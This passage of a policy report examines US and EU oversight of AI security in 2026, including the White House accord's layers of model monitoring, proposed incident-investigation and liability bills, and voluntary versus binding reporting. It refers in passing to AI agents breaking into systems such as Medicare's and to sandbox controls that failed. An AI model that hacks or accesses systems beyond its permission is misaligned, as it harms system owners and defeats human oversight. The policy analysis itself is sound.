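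Some cooperation has survived the dispute. Anthropic still briefed agencies on Mythos, and Michael said in May that the government was handling that model as a separate matter.

### When the customer also gives security advice

The Defense Department buys AI models, and the NSA, which is part of the department, advises developers on security. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with four AI companies, according to Harris and Cho. By May 2026 it had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. The NSA also decides which models qualify for early government access and receives developers' voluntary incident reports. Michael, vice chair of the White House task force, reported on incident standards for developers at the meeting on 12 November.

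An agency in this position may go easy on a supplier it depends on, or be harsh with one that has refused its terms. None of this shows that the NSA has distorted a security finding, but a developer negotiating a contract has an obvious reason to leave an embarrassing near-miss out of its reports. The Commerce Department has a similar problem, because it reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, while its testing centre was evaluating models under a voluntary agreement with the company.

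The government also has influence as a buyer because it can write security terms into contracts, but it must follow such rules itself. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that auditors found 73 of 82 uses of AI at the Department of Agriculture lacked the required authorisation and did not appear in the department's security tracking system. A House bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would require agencies to identify the AI agents on federal networks and to monitor and control their access.

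### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Monitor models in training and in use, and make sure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
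2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the results and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The third layer is the most valuable because so few outsiders have examined developers' controls. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor and decide what that auditor sees. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* sets no deadline and does not require the companies to publish results.

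The White House regards this as an advantage. Trump has repeatedly said that more regulation could slow American technology, and he described the arrangement as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also calls the pledge "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a hearing the next day that companies could stop being morally bound, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The signatories write in the pledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

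### What Congress and others propose

Cantwell and Rounds sent the task force a second letter on 17 November (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They want NIST to write standards for AI agents that look for software flaws, covering test environments, access limits, continuous monitoring and audits. They also want CISA to help banks, hospitals and utilities adopt defensive AI tools, and a national "grand challenge" to measure how much AI can shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and effectively protecting against it.

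Some banks have found unauthorised agents in customer accounts and can't tell whether the customer sent them. NIST's planned guide to agent identity will not help these banks at first, because it leaves out agents that come from outside.

Reuters's *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) discussed the letter alongside a week of technology outages. The homeland security secretary blamed the outages on ageing computers, not cyberattacks. That explanation doesn't address the senators' case, which they based on other events, including AI's discovery of old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites.

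The senators' letters are requests with no binding force. The table compares the accord and the letters with the main bills, other proposals, and the European Union's law.

| Route | Who must do what | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies run controls and hire an outside auditor | No date in the quoted text | The auditor and the company's board |
| Cantwell–Rounds letters | The task force writes a plan, NIST writes standards, CISA spreads defensive tools | The plan is to set milestones | Independent tests and audits |
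| Markey's investigations bill | Companies answer subpoenas after a major incident | Only if it passes | An independent five-member board |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A new board finds the causes of major incidents and recommends changes | Only if it passes | Congress oversees the board, which would sit inside CISA |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers use reasonable safeguards against hacking by their agents | Only if it passes | Courts |
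| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers publish safety and security frameworks and undergo audits | Only if it passes | Auditors, overseen by the Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's proposal of 1 December | Developers prove that their safeguards are adequate | When a model is about to reach a set level of capability | Left open |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models secure them and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 for new models | The European Commission |

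Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven hacks. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the president would appoint the board's members to five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would not assign legal blame. It would examine attacks and near-misses, and organisations could report near-misses anonymously.

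The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November, would also avoid assigning liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Its board could draw on CISA's technical knowledge, but CISA relies on the companies' goodwill for its other work, so Markey's separate board would probably find it easier to criticise them.

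The AI Agent Accountability Act is much tougher. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and still failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Another House bill, from July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

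None of the bills was close to becoming law in November. The most serious effort may be a bipartisan safety bill that Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz in September, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### State and European duties

Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement for developers. The Great American AI Act could override such a requirement, because the June draft would place a three-year block on state laws that regulate AI models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would replace them with national audits and also renew the law that protects companies when they share threat information. One national audit would be simpler for developers than several state ones, but if Congress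 made it weaker, states could not fill the gap until the three years ended.

OpenAI has itself called for mandatory national rules. These would spare it a patchwork of state laws and bind rivals that have not paused their training, so its interests may partly coincide with the public's.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover if they refuse a formal request for information or answer it misleadingly. This power took effect in August 2026, the same month the Commission requested security information. The US National Cyber Director asked similar questions in the spring, but American companies could decline to answer them.

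### How did voluntary work do in 2026?

The best argument for voluntary work is that agencies can publish advice quickly, though organizations may still be slow to follow it. The American agencies published their practices for agent incidents three months after Hugging Face announced its break-in, though they had started the work earlier. At that time, CISA was still trying to finish the rule for a reporting law that Congress had passed in 2022.

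Voluntary work is also supposed to encourage candour, and it did in the joint testing of ChatGPT Agent, but notices of the summer's incidents often came late. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI in September to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to safety information about its models, the company pointed to the report it had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

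Events gave more support to the argument that techniques change too quickly for law. A law that copied the sandbox controls OpenAI finished in August would have required every developer to install a design that failed within a month. A duty to notify victims avoids this problem because it doesn't prescribe a technical design.

### What would duties have changed?

A law could cover companies that haven't signed the accord, such as Microsoft and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that also reported an incident late. But American laws aimed at developers wouldn't apply to a hacker who runs a DeepSeek model on his own computer, so they can't replace the defence of infrastructure.

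Binding rules would also make reports easier to compare. Public counts of the summer's cases range from about 30 accounts to tens of thousands of incidents, because everyone counts something different. If every developer had to use the same definition and form, an unusually high figure might mean that a company was careless or that it monitored its agents unusually well, and an auditor would have to find out which.

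In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. If the law had required it to notify a victim within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days before the actual email. The deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the break-in any sooner, however. Because the clock starts only at discovery, such a rule may even give companies an incentive not to look. The phrase "had reason to know" in the Hawley–Murphy bill would reduce that incentive, as would an audit of the company's monitoring.

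The wording of a duty matters as much as its existence. California's reporting law, for example, would not have helped Australia. A more useful law would require that a system's owner be warned whenever an agent enters the system without permission.

Heavy penalties would give companies' lawyers another reason to keep near-miss reports short. Markey's board would reduce this problem somewhat because it would not assign blame, and it could still subpoena information that a company did not want to share. In the Hugging Face case, it could have demanded the records of the two earlier alarms, which OpenAI had left out of the outside review. Congress could combine such a board with liability, as long as plaintiffs and prosecutors could not use what companies told the board.

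Developers might also gain from binding rules. The government already has severe powers over them, and in 2026 it used export controls and a supply chain designation against one company, Anthropic. With a published rule, all developers would know in advance what they have to do and what happens if they don't. Anthropic had no such warning, according to the former officials, who say the Pentagon announced its decision before completing the review the law requires.

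Any duty would need people to enforce it. If CAISSI received a thousand near-miss reports a year and each took a specialist two days to read and follow up, the work would occupy about nine people full-time. Developers could pay for their own audits, as banks do, but somebody in government would still have to read the results and notice what the auditors had missed.
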